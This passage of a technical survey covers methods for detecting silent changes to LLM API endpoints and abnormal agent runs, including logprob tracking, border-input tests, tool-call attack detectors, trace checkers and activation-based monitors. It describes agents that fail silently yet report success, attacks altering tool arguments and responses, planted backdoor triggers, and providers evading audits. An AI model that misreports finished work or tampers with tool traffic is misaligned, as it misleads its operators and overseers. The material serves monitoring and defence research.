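5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
6. Run a permutation test on the result.

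Suppose the endpoint returns only two tokens. The first averages −0.70 before and −0.75 after, and the second averages −1.20 before and −1.10 after. The statistic is the mean absolute difference, (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. If 20 out of 1,000 random splits give at least 0.075, the p-value is 0.02.

The permutation test is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects how the hardware carries out and rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A detector that looked for exact equality would constantly raise false alarms. Raising the temperature doesn't add to this noise, because the log probabilities are computed before a token is sampled.

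The main limitation is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of endpoints returned when Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 of them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The method can also miss a change that affects only later tokens. For example, if a provider shortened replies by encouraging the model to stop sooner, the first token could stay the same.

### How small a change the tests can find

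To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on new examples, for 1 to 512 steps with one example per step. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have between a thousandth and all of their weights removed. The training examples are ordinary conversations between users and GPT-4, which makes the changes realistic and hard to spot. The team applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, producing 290 altered versions.

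The team tested each version against the original 1,000 times and compared the results with 1,000 tests of the original against itself. Each test used ten replies per prompt on each side. The team mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. The comparison included a knowledge test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | Output per round | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year, hourly |
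|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 token for 1 prompt | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 5 tokens for each of 100 prompts | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt each hour. Logprob tracking is clearly more accurate than Model Equality Testing. Its advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap and the comparison includes only five models. Logprob tracking costs less than a thousandth as much as either method.

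The overall AUC also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the benchmark, so sensitivity to a particular change is easier to interpret. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half of the weights were removed, and the algebra questions reached it when a sixteenth were removed. Logprob tracking reached it with about one weight in a thousand removed, the smallest amount in the benchmark, and could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over "x".

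All three methods did poorly on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA can move a model in far fewer directions, so it moves the model less. In one model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

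TinyChange may make LoRA look harder to detect than it usually is, because it uses the same very low learning rate (the size of each training step) for both kinds of fine-tuning. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA versions at a rate 100 times as high and detected changes within the first pass through 500 examples. TinyChange also contains no quantized models, although quantization to save money is one of the changes customers most suspect.

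### Prompts that sit on a tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for these endpoints that needs only the output tokens. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest probability.

Before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate *i* a score *z*ᵢ. At temperature *T*, the probability of picking that candidate is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). A low temperature therefore magnifies differences between scores. Suppose "Total" and "Invoice" both score 10 for some prompt, and every other token scores far lower. Each of the two then appears half the time at any temperature. The provider then makes a tiny update that raises the score of "Total" to 10.01.

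| Temperature | Share of "Total" before | Share of "Total" after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

At temperature 1, it would take roughly 250,000 replies to detect this update four times out of five with a 5% false alarm rate. At temperature 0.001, ten replies would be enough, because they would almost certainly all be "Total". If the top two tokens were equally likely, the chance of ten identical replies would be 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

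A low temperature helps only if there is a tie. Had "Total" led by a full point from the start, it would have been the answer practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, both before and after the update. For two candidate tokens, the measure that Chauvin and colleagues use for how detectable a small change is comes to

*p*(1 − *p*)*g*²/*T*²,

where *p* is the probability of one of the tokens and *g* is how fast the change moves their scores apart. With a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4, so the measure grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. Without one, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the growth of 1/*T*², and the measure falls to zero. The one exception with a tie is a change that moves the tied scores by exactly the same amount, so that *g* is zero.

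Ties between two scores are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to fluctuations between identical requests. When two scores differ by less than these fluctuations, the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. The noise that complicates logprob tracking therefore helps an auditor find border inputs. It probably also limits how small a change border inputs can reveal, because the model would still output both tokens after a shift much smaller than the fluctuations.

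To find border inputs, the auditor sends many random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three draws reveal both three times out of four, compared with half the time for two draws and seven times out of eight for four. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests with either two or three draws per prompt, and about 455 with four. Three draws always require slightly fewer requests than two, and four require fewer than three only if more than three-quarters of prompts are border inputs. In the laboratory, 20,000 prompts per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, but some commercial endpoints yielded none.

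The auditor then collects a reference sample of perhaps 50 replies to each border input and later compares it with a few new replies. The simplest test raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not the other. But if two tokens are equally likely and there are only three new replies, all three will be identical a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm on an unchanged model.

Chauvin and colleagues reduce this problem by using five border inputs. For each input, they compute the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples, and then they average the five distances. If a tie breaks, the shares go from 50:50 to 100:0 and the distance is 0.5, so the average is also 0.5 if all five ties break. If the model hasn't changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when each of the five prompts happens to give three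 identical replies, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

On an extended TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, had an AUC of only 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Logprob tracking was slightly more accurate than B3IT. Its quoted price is $0.14, lower than B3IT's because it uses one reply an hour instead of 15, and the price per reply is about the same.

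### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Tracking an endpoint over time can't reveal that the provider served the wrong model from the first day. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can run a trusted copy locally and compare the endpoint with it. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for this comparison. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy.

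The test finds each token's position in the local model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and scores a reply by the average logarithm of these positions. It then ranks the endpoint's reply by score among the 100 local replies. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, just as a normal run is equally likely to take any place among the baseline runs in a conformal p-value. The auditor uses the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly.

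Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to a different model. They measured *power*, the chance of detecting the substitution at a 5% false alarm rate, and averaged it over all shares of substituted replies from 0% to 100%. A test with no ability to detect substitution would score about 0.05. The comparison test in the table uses the Model Equality Testing statistic with the same total of 100 requests to the endpoint.

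| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions, which differ less from the original. Both were much better at detecting hidden instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on these.

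Cai and colleagues tested several other methods and found similar limits. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit quantized version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family and developer, but almost never its size or whether it was quantized. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%.

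Mixing models made detection harder still. When only 20% of replies came from an 8-bit version, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. This agrees with the square law for faults that affect a small share of traffic. The underlying statistic shrinks with the square of the share, so at 20% it is a twenty-fifth of its size when every reply comes from the 8-bit version.

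### Providers that treat test queries differently

All of these results assume that the provider treats test queries like any others. A dishonest provider that recognised them could answer them with the original model and everything else with a cheaper one. If someone sends "x" every hour, the provider could probably tell that they are monitoring the model. Individual border inputs are less obvious, but B3IT sends the same few repeatedly, which could also reveal the monitoring.

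Chauvin and colleagues reply that special treatment would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. These incentives may deter large companies, but they are no guarantee. The rank-based test makes audit prompts harder to recognise because it takes them from real conversations and sends each only once. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knew exactly how the audit worked.

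Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based only on software is reliable against a determined provider. They suggest *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can certify which program and weights are running. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. The slowdown seems tolerable, but the provider has to install the system and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. When a change is accidental, such as an update that someone forgot to announce, tests that use a few output tokens don't have to withstand a provider trying to evade them.

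### How sample size and checking interval set the delay

If an auditor needs *n* new replies to detect a change and collects one every *d* hours, the detection delay is at least about *n* × *d* hours. Requesting all *n* replies at every check cuts the delay to at most *d* hours, but costs *n* times as much.

Even when a change is very large, the permitted false alarm rate sets a minimum for *n*. A permutation test with three replies on each side has only 20 possible splits. The real split and its mirror image give the same statistic, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. With hourly checks, an alarm threshold of 0.1 could produce more than two false alarms a day. To keep false alarms below one a year, the auditor needs nine replies on each side, which takes nine hours at one request an hour.

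A stored reference sample shortens the wait. With 50 old replies and three new ones, there are 23,426 possible splits, so three hours are enough. But the reference may be outdated if, for example, the server's load has changed since the auditor collected it.

The table compares four schedules for a change large enough to separate all the new replies from the old. For B3IT, this means all five ties break. The costs again use GPT-4.1's prices. The false alarm rates assume that the ties are perfectly even and that replies are exchangeable while the model is unchanged.

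| Schedule | Longest delay | False alarms per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs, one request an hour, 9 old and 9 new replies | 9 hours | 0.4 | $0.14 |
| Logprobs, one request an hour, 50 old and 3 new replies | 3 hours | 0.4 | $0.14 |
| B3IT, 15 requests every hour | 1 hour | 9 | $2.20 |
| B3IT, 15 requests once a day | 24 hours | 0.4 | $0.09 |

An auditor running B3IT hourly could require two alarms in a row. That would add an hour to the detection delay but make false alarms extremely rare if successive checks were independent. They may not be, because requests sent close together can share the same hardware and load. Spreading the requests over the hour captures normal variation better.

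Smaller changes take longer to detect. To monitor live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues sent one logprob request an hour and compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. Six hours after a change, a quarter of the newer window comes from the changed model, so the statistic has reached about a quarter of its peak. It gets there after 24 hours and then falls, because the older window also starts to fill with replies from the changed model.

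Their rule raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Ignoring noise and the second condition, a change with a full effect of 4 crosses the first threshold after about 6 hours, and one with an effect of 2 after about 12. A change with an effect of 0.9 never crosses it. An effect of 1.0 is large, since it means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule produces few false alarms, but it is much less sensitive than the method was on TinyChange. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM instead, which could accumulate evidence of smaller changes.

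### Changes that do no harm

A test that detects one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that don't affect users' work. A new processor or faster software can shift log probabilities without making invoice totals less accurate. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, Model Equality Testing flagged an endpoint every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. Once they restored the space, the test flagged it about 21% of the time. Greater sensitivity makes this problem worse. None of these tests identifies the cause of a change or shows whether the new model is better or worse.

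Chauvin and colleagues argue that any change is worth detecting because every systematic difference can affect the reproducibility of research or the reliability of an application, so providers should disclose it. They also see logprob tracking as a cheap first check that can trigger a more thorough investigation. The first argument is strong when the norm is that the model stays the same. A researcher repeating an experiment needs the same model, and a regulator's approval may apply only to the version it examined. For these users, even a harmless update is an anomaly because it departs from the stated norm.

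The invoice company's norm is that totals are correct, so the second argument matters more to it. The company could set aside 1,000 invoices with checked totals and run them through the endpoint only after an alarm. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 3%, it would expect about 30 errors instead of 10, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. Running all 1,000 every hour would cost far more than the tracking, but running them after an alarm is affordable as long as alarms are rare. The company would still have to check some ordinary totals between alarms, since changes in its invoices may cause errors even when the model stays the same.

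## Experiments: finding abnormal agent runs from partial records

An agent can fail even when its model hasn't changed. It may choose the wrong tool, repeat the same steps or give up halfway, and then report in fluent prose that the job is done. If the run also produces no crash or error message, researchers call it a *silent failure*. Tests of the endpoint can't reveal one, so the operator needs a record of the run itself. Signals higher on the ladder usually take more resources to log, and experiments on agents give some idea of what each one adds to detection.

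### Counts, durations and tokens

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested how well abnormal runs can be identified from a short numerical summary of each run. They used two systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. One answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents. They ran the first on 525 requests with each combination of three system prompts and three language models, for a total of 4,725 runs (the paper's headline figure of 4,275 appears to be a misprint). The second system produced 894 runs.

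They reduced each run to 16 features, including token counts, durations, prompt lengths and the numbers of steps, agents and tools. A run counted as anomalous if it deviated from the path an expert had set out for the request, called any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. By this definition, more than 60% of the runs in each system were anomalous.

The table compares three detectors. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, SVDD (support vector data description) draws a boundary around normal runs, and K-means groups similar runs and flags small or sparse groups. The counts were calculated from the published scores.

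| Detector | Training data | Stock market: caught | Stock market: false alarms | Writing: caught | Writing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Normal and anomalous runs | 425 of 438 | 1 of 271 | 85 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 422 of 438 | 9 of 271 | 84 of 86 | 12 of 49 |
| K-means | Unlabelled runs | 418 of 438 | 84 of 271 | 70 of 86 | 7 of 49 |

Labelled anomalies reduced false alarms but hardly increased the number of anomalies caught. An operator with only normal runs could therefore get most of the benefit.

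However, the task was easier than it looks, because the labels partly restate the most influential features, which were the numbers of tools, steps, distinct steps and agents. Any repeated call made a run anomalous by definition, and about half of the anomalies contained one. An operator could find these runs, and those with recorded errors, using two simple rules. The harder cases are runs that strayed from the expected path without repeating a call or recording an error. Pathak and colleagues found that missed anomalies tended to be of this kind, with counts in the normal range, and SVDD missed all 13 of the stock-market anomalies that XGBoost missed. They also list an answer that omits requested information as a silent failure, but their labels don't cover it, so a run that follows the expected path with no repeated calls or recorded errors counts as normal even if its answer is useless.

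In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) judged runs by their outcome instead. Their agent served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and the final state of the database showed whether it had done what the customer asked. It succeeded in 64 of 660 runs. The number of steps separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.670 for a detector of repeated cycles.

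These results are much weaker than the near-perfect ones in the first study. The measures and agents differ, but a gap is to be expected once the labels no longer depend on the counts. In most failures, the agent left the task undone by stopping or handing the customer to a human, and it can do either without repeating anything. Failed runs were longer than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the shop. Transcript length had an AUC of 0.740 on airline runs and 0.456 on shop runs, so a length limit tuned on one service would be useless on the other.

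### Metadata against content

The next level of logging records individual tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared metadata and content as signals for detecting attacks on calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. The attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. About four-fifths of the attacks changed both.

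For each call, the metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a *hash* of the arguments, a number that shows whether two calls' arguments differ but not how. The content features were *embeddings* of the arguments and the response, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Zavrak fed both kinds of record to graph neural networks, which link each call to its neighbours and to later calls that reuse its results.

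The results depended heavily on how Zavrak split the sessions between training and testing. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets, so a detector can learn patterns specific to each task instead of the signs of an attack. Keeping all sessions from a task in the same set prevents this. The table gives the AUC of one graph network under both splits.

| Record | Random split | Split by task |
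|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

On new tasks, detection from metadata was only moderately better than guessing, and most of its apparent performance had come from recognising tasks. The drop in performance was much smaller for detection from content.

Simple detectors did best. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.975 on the content features, after Zavrak combined the embeddings of all calls in each session into one summary. The best graph network and logistic regression, a much simpler method, both reached 0.917. The links between calls therefore added little. XGBoost caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of normal sessions. On a second dataset, with 2,084 tools and typically two or three calls per session, it caught only 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of normal sessions, although Zavrak had trained it on that dataset too.

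The comparison probably overstates the advantage of content. The attacks were designed to change arguments and responses, so the evidence was in the content. The metadata detector also received no times, token counts or costs. Zavrak reports metadata results only for graph networks, not for XGBoost, which did better on content. The normal sessions came from eight language models and all the attacks from one, so a content detector might partly have learned that model's style. Zavrak acknowledges this possibility and could not rule it out.

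In the airline and shop runs, the order was reversed. Naagarajan and Streif used the same embedding program as Zavrak to measure how far an agent's text was from the text of successful runs. This measure had an AUC of 0.551, well below that of the step count. An agent that gives up writes much the same polite sentences as one that succeeds. The text measure's AUC also depended on which model played the customer. In an earlier set of runs, it fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when an open model replaced GPT-4o in that role.

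So metadata can be enough to detect faults that change how much an agent does or which tools it uses, but it works poorly for faults that change only what the agent passes to its tools. An operator who can't predict the fault also needs some content and a detector that makes good use of it.

### One run seen from both records

Suppose the invoice company has an agent that reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order and approves payment. One day it makes these six calls.

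| Call | Tool | Hash | Response length | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice | 5127 | 412 | Invoice 4471 | Harlan Ltd, order 7310, $2,480 |
| 2 | Find order | 0931 | 198 | 7310 | Harlan Ltd, $1,840 |
| 3 | Find order | 7745 | 201 | 7311 | Ostrow Ltd, $960 |
| 4 | Find order | 2206 | 197 | 7312 | Harlan Ltd, $310 |
| 5 | Find order | 8413 | 203 | 7313 | Ostrow Ltd, $2,480 |
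| 6 | Approve payment | 6650 | 54 | Invoice 4471, order 7313 | Approved |

An observer with only the metadata sees the first four columns, which show that the agent called one tool four times in a row, with different arguments each time, and that every call succeeded. A rule against exact repeats would not flag this run because the hashes differ. A rule against calling any tool twice would, but it would also flag a legitimate run on an invoice that covers four orders, and the metadata of the two runs could be almost identical.

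As the last two columns show, the order on the invoice was for the wrong amount, so the agent tried neighbouring order numbers until it found an order for $2,480, which belonged to another supplier. From call 3 onwards, it used order numbers that appeared neither on the invoice nor in any earlier result. A rule that checks for this could raise an alarm three calls before the payment.

A detector may still miss this fault when the content is stored. "7310" and "7313" are nearly the same text, so their embeddings will be close. In Zavrak's test, a graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 21 of the 57 that changed arguments alone. A rule that checks where the order number came from is likely to work better for this fault than a measure of similarity. The company could apply the rule during each call and store only a yes or no, which would keep suppliers'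 details out of the log.

### Templates learned from normal runs

Writing such rules by hand takes time. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), developed for security monitoring, derives them from normal runs. It needs the inputs and outputs of every tool call and the order of the calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all of this without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

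One of TraceAegis's test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It extracts symptoms, analyses them and then consults one or more departments. TraceAegis learns from past runs which tools come first and which are interchangeable. It then splits a run that visits orthopaedics and psychiatry into two shorter paths, one for each department, so the order of the visits doesn't matter. For each path, a language model summarises the conditions that normally lead to it, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

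TraceAegis checks that a new run's paths have occurred before and that their conditions hold. A run that consults a department before extracting any symptoms fails the first check. One that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic passes the first check but fails the second. The invoice agent's run would also follow a familiar path, so TraceAegis would catch it only if it had learned that the suppliers must match.

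Liu, Ruan and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, one for a clinic and one for procurement requests. With the two best language models, TraceAegis caught 93% to 97% of the abnormal runs. Judging by the published scores, it also flagged 3% to 8% of the normal runs, and that share rose to between 22% and 36% with the weakest model. DeepSeek-V3 caught 78% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs on its own and 96% as part of TraceAegis. Much of the gain came from splitting runs into shorter paths. Without this step, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

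In a trial at a technology company, TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the sequence of steps. The agent tested had a fixed five-stage workflow, which suits the method. A coding agent that chooses a new sequence for every task would probably trigger the path check constantly.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, used fuller transcripts and tried to find the faulty step as well as the faulty run. At each step, their detector sees the agent's written thought, its action and the result, along with the original task. Few transcripts with marked faults exist, so they made their own:

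1. Take a successful run from an existing collection, and keep it if a language model judges the reasoning sound.
2. Choose a step, preferably not an early one, and insert a fault. This can be a flawed thought, a wrong action, a pointless detour or a reason to stop that the agent ignores.
3. Have a language model write the rest of the run as though the agent hadn't noticed.
4. Mark the altered step as the fault, and pair the run with its original.

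This gave 63,484 runs, half of them normal, in five areas including mathematics, programming and web browsing. Human reviewers checked 500 runs and agreed with about 95% of the marks. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a transcript and output a verdict and the location of the first fault.

On new runs of the same kinds of task, TrajAD averaged an F1 of 82% across the normal and anomalous classes, compared with 70% for the same model before fine-tuning. It located the fault in 54% of cases, up from 6%. The largest model tested without fine-tuning had 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

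To count as correct, TrajAD had to give the right step number and describe roughly the right content. The second condition matters because models in preliminary tests scored about 71.5% on location, often by guessing the number without identifying the fault. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar problem in three sets of runs in which most agents had given up, where always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. This happened because the labels, by convention, put the fault at the point where the agent gave up. In a larger collection, only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible. For the others, there may be no good answer to the question of which step was faulty.

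TrajAD is meant to check a run every few steps and return the agent to the point before the fault. However, its main test used completed runs, so the detector's input also included the consequences of each fault. During a live run, it would have to detect a fault before most of those consequences appeared. The published accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well it would work as an early alarm.

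### Looking inside the model

Some detectors read the model's internals before it writes anything. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use the fact that a model processes text in successive layers, each of which adjusts the output of the one before. The adjustments are usually smooth, and the authors expect a malicious prompt to cause unusual jumps. Their method works as follows:

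1. At the last token of the prompt, record the output of every layer and subtract the output of the previous one.
2. For each layer, measure how far this difference is from its average on 200 normal prompts, in standard deviations.
3. Combine the layers' scores into one distance, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to vary together.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a level that about 90% of the normal prompts stayed below.

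The method raises an alarm before the first word of the reply and needs almost no extra computation. In tests on four models, it stopped an average of 91% to 99% of prompts that triggered hidden behaviour planted during training, depending on the model. In the same tests, it also flagged 12% to 16% of normal prompts. It caught between 62% and 100% of prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules, depending on the model and technique.

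Min and colleagues tested single prompts, but false alarms accumulate when an agent calls its model repeatedly. At a false-alarm rate of 12% per call, a normal run of ten independent calls would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. An operator would need a much higher threshold, which would miss more attacks.

The internal detector of Naagarajan and Streif gives a better idea of what this rung adds for whole runs. At each step, it records the output of the model's final layer just before the agent acts, and it scores a run by the step that differs most from successful runs. Its AUC was 0.787, a modest gain over the 0.716 from counting steps. When they dropped every run with a tool error, the AUC fell to 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720, so failures without tool errors remained hard to detect even from inside the model.

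### Why the headline figures don't compare

Zavrak's review of earlier work mentions a detection rate of up to 98% for Pathak and colleagues and a false alarm rate of 66.7% for a detector in Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). These figures measure different things, so they don't show that one approach works and the other doesn't. The 98% is the share of all stock-market runs that XGBoost classified correctly. The false alarm rates to compare with the 66.7% are 0.4% for the stock-market system and 12% for the writing system.

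Zavrak lists both detectors as tree-based, but Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights to read execution records. Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the training data concerned attacks. The model labelled 10 of 15 normal runs malicious and the other five suspicious. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 38% to 88%. One run labelled as data theft was a routine job in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, with examples, made no difference. The result is good evidence that a detector needs normal runs in its training data, but we can learn little from it about how much can be detected from execution records.

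The table sets out what each study needed and found. Where there are two figures, they are for the study's two systems or datasets.

| Study | Signals required | Labelled examples | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, XGBoost | 16 summary features | Normal and anomalous runs | 98%; 95% | 0.4%; 12% | After the run |
| Pathak and colleagues, SVDD | 16 summary features | Normal runs | 96%; 90% | 3%; 24% | After the run |
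| Zavrak, XGBoost | Arguments and responses | Normal and attacked sessions | AUC 0.975; 0.758 | 7%; 27% | After the run |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues, two best models | Tool inputs, outputs and order | Normal runs | 93% to 97% | 3% to 8% | After the run |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Task, thoughts, actions and results | Normal runs and runs with marked faults | F1 82%; fault located in 54% | Not reported | Designed for use during the run |
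| Naagarajan and Streif, internal detector | Final layer's output at each step | Successful runs | AUC 0.787 | Set to 10% | After the run |
| Min and colleagues | Every layer's output | 200 normal prompts | Stops 91% to 99% of planted triggers | 12% to 16% per prompt | Before each reply |
| Del Rosario | Agents, tools, parameters, times and status codes | Mostly attacks | 30% | 67% | After the run |

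### Whether the results would transfer

Synthetic anomalies may contain clues that real ones lack. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the inserted fault, whereas the normal runs came from another source, so a detector could learn to detect the change of author. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by leaving out of training all tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. On those tasks, F1 was 83%, almost the same as with training on them, but the share of faults located fell from 53% to 38%. This is encouraging for new tasks, but the same process generated the training and test faults, so the test doesn't establish how the detector would handle natural ones.

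The range of tasks is also narrow. Pathak and colleagues studied two applications, TraceAegis's benchmark has two agents, and Zavrak's main dataset has 80 tasks. The 4,725 stock-market runs came from only 525 requests, each repeated nine times. Pathak and colleagues report only the proportions of their data split, and if they divided the runs at random, most test requests would also have appeared in training. Zavrak's results suggest how much this overlap can inflate the measured performance of a detector that relies on metadata. Naagarajan and Streif caution that their internal detector must be recalibrated whenever the agent changes.

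Low base rates would also make most alarms false. If 1% of sessions were attacks, only about 12% of the alarms from Zavrak's XGBoost detector would be real, even with its best catch and false alarm rates. For Naagarajan and Streif's detector, the figure would be 6%. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

An operator can at least check a detector's false alarm rate on its own agent and tasks with little effort. If the invoice company ran a detector on 300 successful runs and got 21 alarms, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 11%.

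## Replayed failures: how early an alarm can come

Researchers tested most agent detectors on finished runs, too late for an alarm to prevent a failure. To see how early an alarm could have come, they can replay a recorded run step by step, giving the detector only the data available at each step, and compare the time of the first alarm with the time of the failure. Much of this work concerns robots, because their failures are often visible on video and a laboratory can record hundreds of runs of the same task.

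### What a lead time depends on

Suppose a robot is folding a towel. Its grip starts to slip at 30 seconds, it drops the towel at 35, and a supervisor gives up on the run at 45. If a detector raises an alarm at 33 seconds, its lead time is −3, 2 or 12 seconds, depending on whether the failure is the slip, the drop or the supervisor giving up.

For *SAFE* (2025), a study of robots that follow written instructions, annotators watched videos of failed runs and marked the moment when they would have taken over. This was easy when a robot broke something. When a robot froze but might have recovered, or kept missing the same object until time ran out, the annotators waited for a few seconds of freezing or a few missed attempts before marking a failure. If a robot was doing well but ran out of time, they marked the end of the run. Marking failures this late makes alarms look earlier relative to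 the failure.

The evaluator also has to decide how long before a failure an alarm can come and still count. If any earlier alarm counts, a detector that raises one in the first second of every run will be credited with predicting every failure with the longest possible lead time. The evaluator therefore has to replay successful runs too and report how many of them set off the alarm.

Successful runs can also make results misleading, because they are often shorter than failed ones. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue to the time limit. A detector that only measured run length would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* scores all runs of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

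### Learning from successful runs

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. A model called a *policy* controls each robot, using camera images and the robot's position to calculate its next few movements. FAIL-Detect learns only from successes, because there are too many ways to fail for anyone to collect examples of them all.

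Xu and colleagues tried several scores. The most consistent, logpZO, works as follows:

1. Summarise the current camera images and the robot's position as a list of numbers, *O*.
2. Train a network *f* on successful demonstrations to turn such lists into random noise that follows a standard bell curve.
3. During a run, compute *Z* = *O* + *f*(*O*), which estimates the noise for the current scene.
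4. Add up the squares of the numbers in *Z*. This sum is the score.

A familiar scene produces ordinary noise. An unfamiliar one tends to produce larger numbers, and so a higher score.

The alarm threshold varies over the run because some stages of a task normally score higher than others. One group of successful runs provides the average score at each time step. A second group provides the largest rise above that average in each run, relative to the usual spread. The threshold is set so that about 95% of successful runs never cross it. As with conformal p-values, the guarantee requires new runs to resemble the baseline, but here it covers a whole run instead of one reading.

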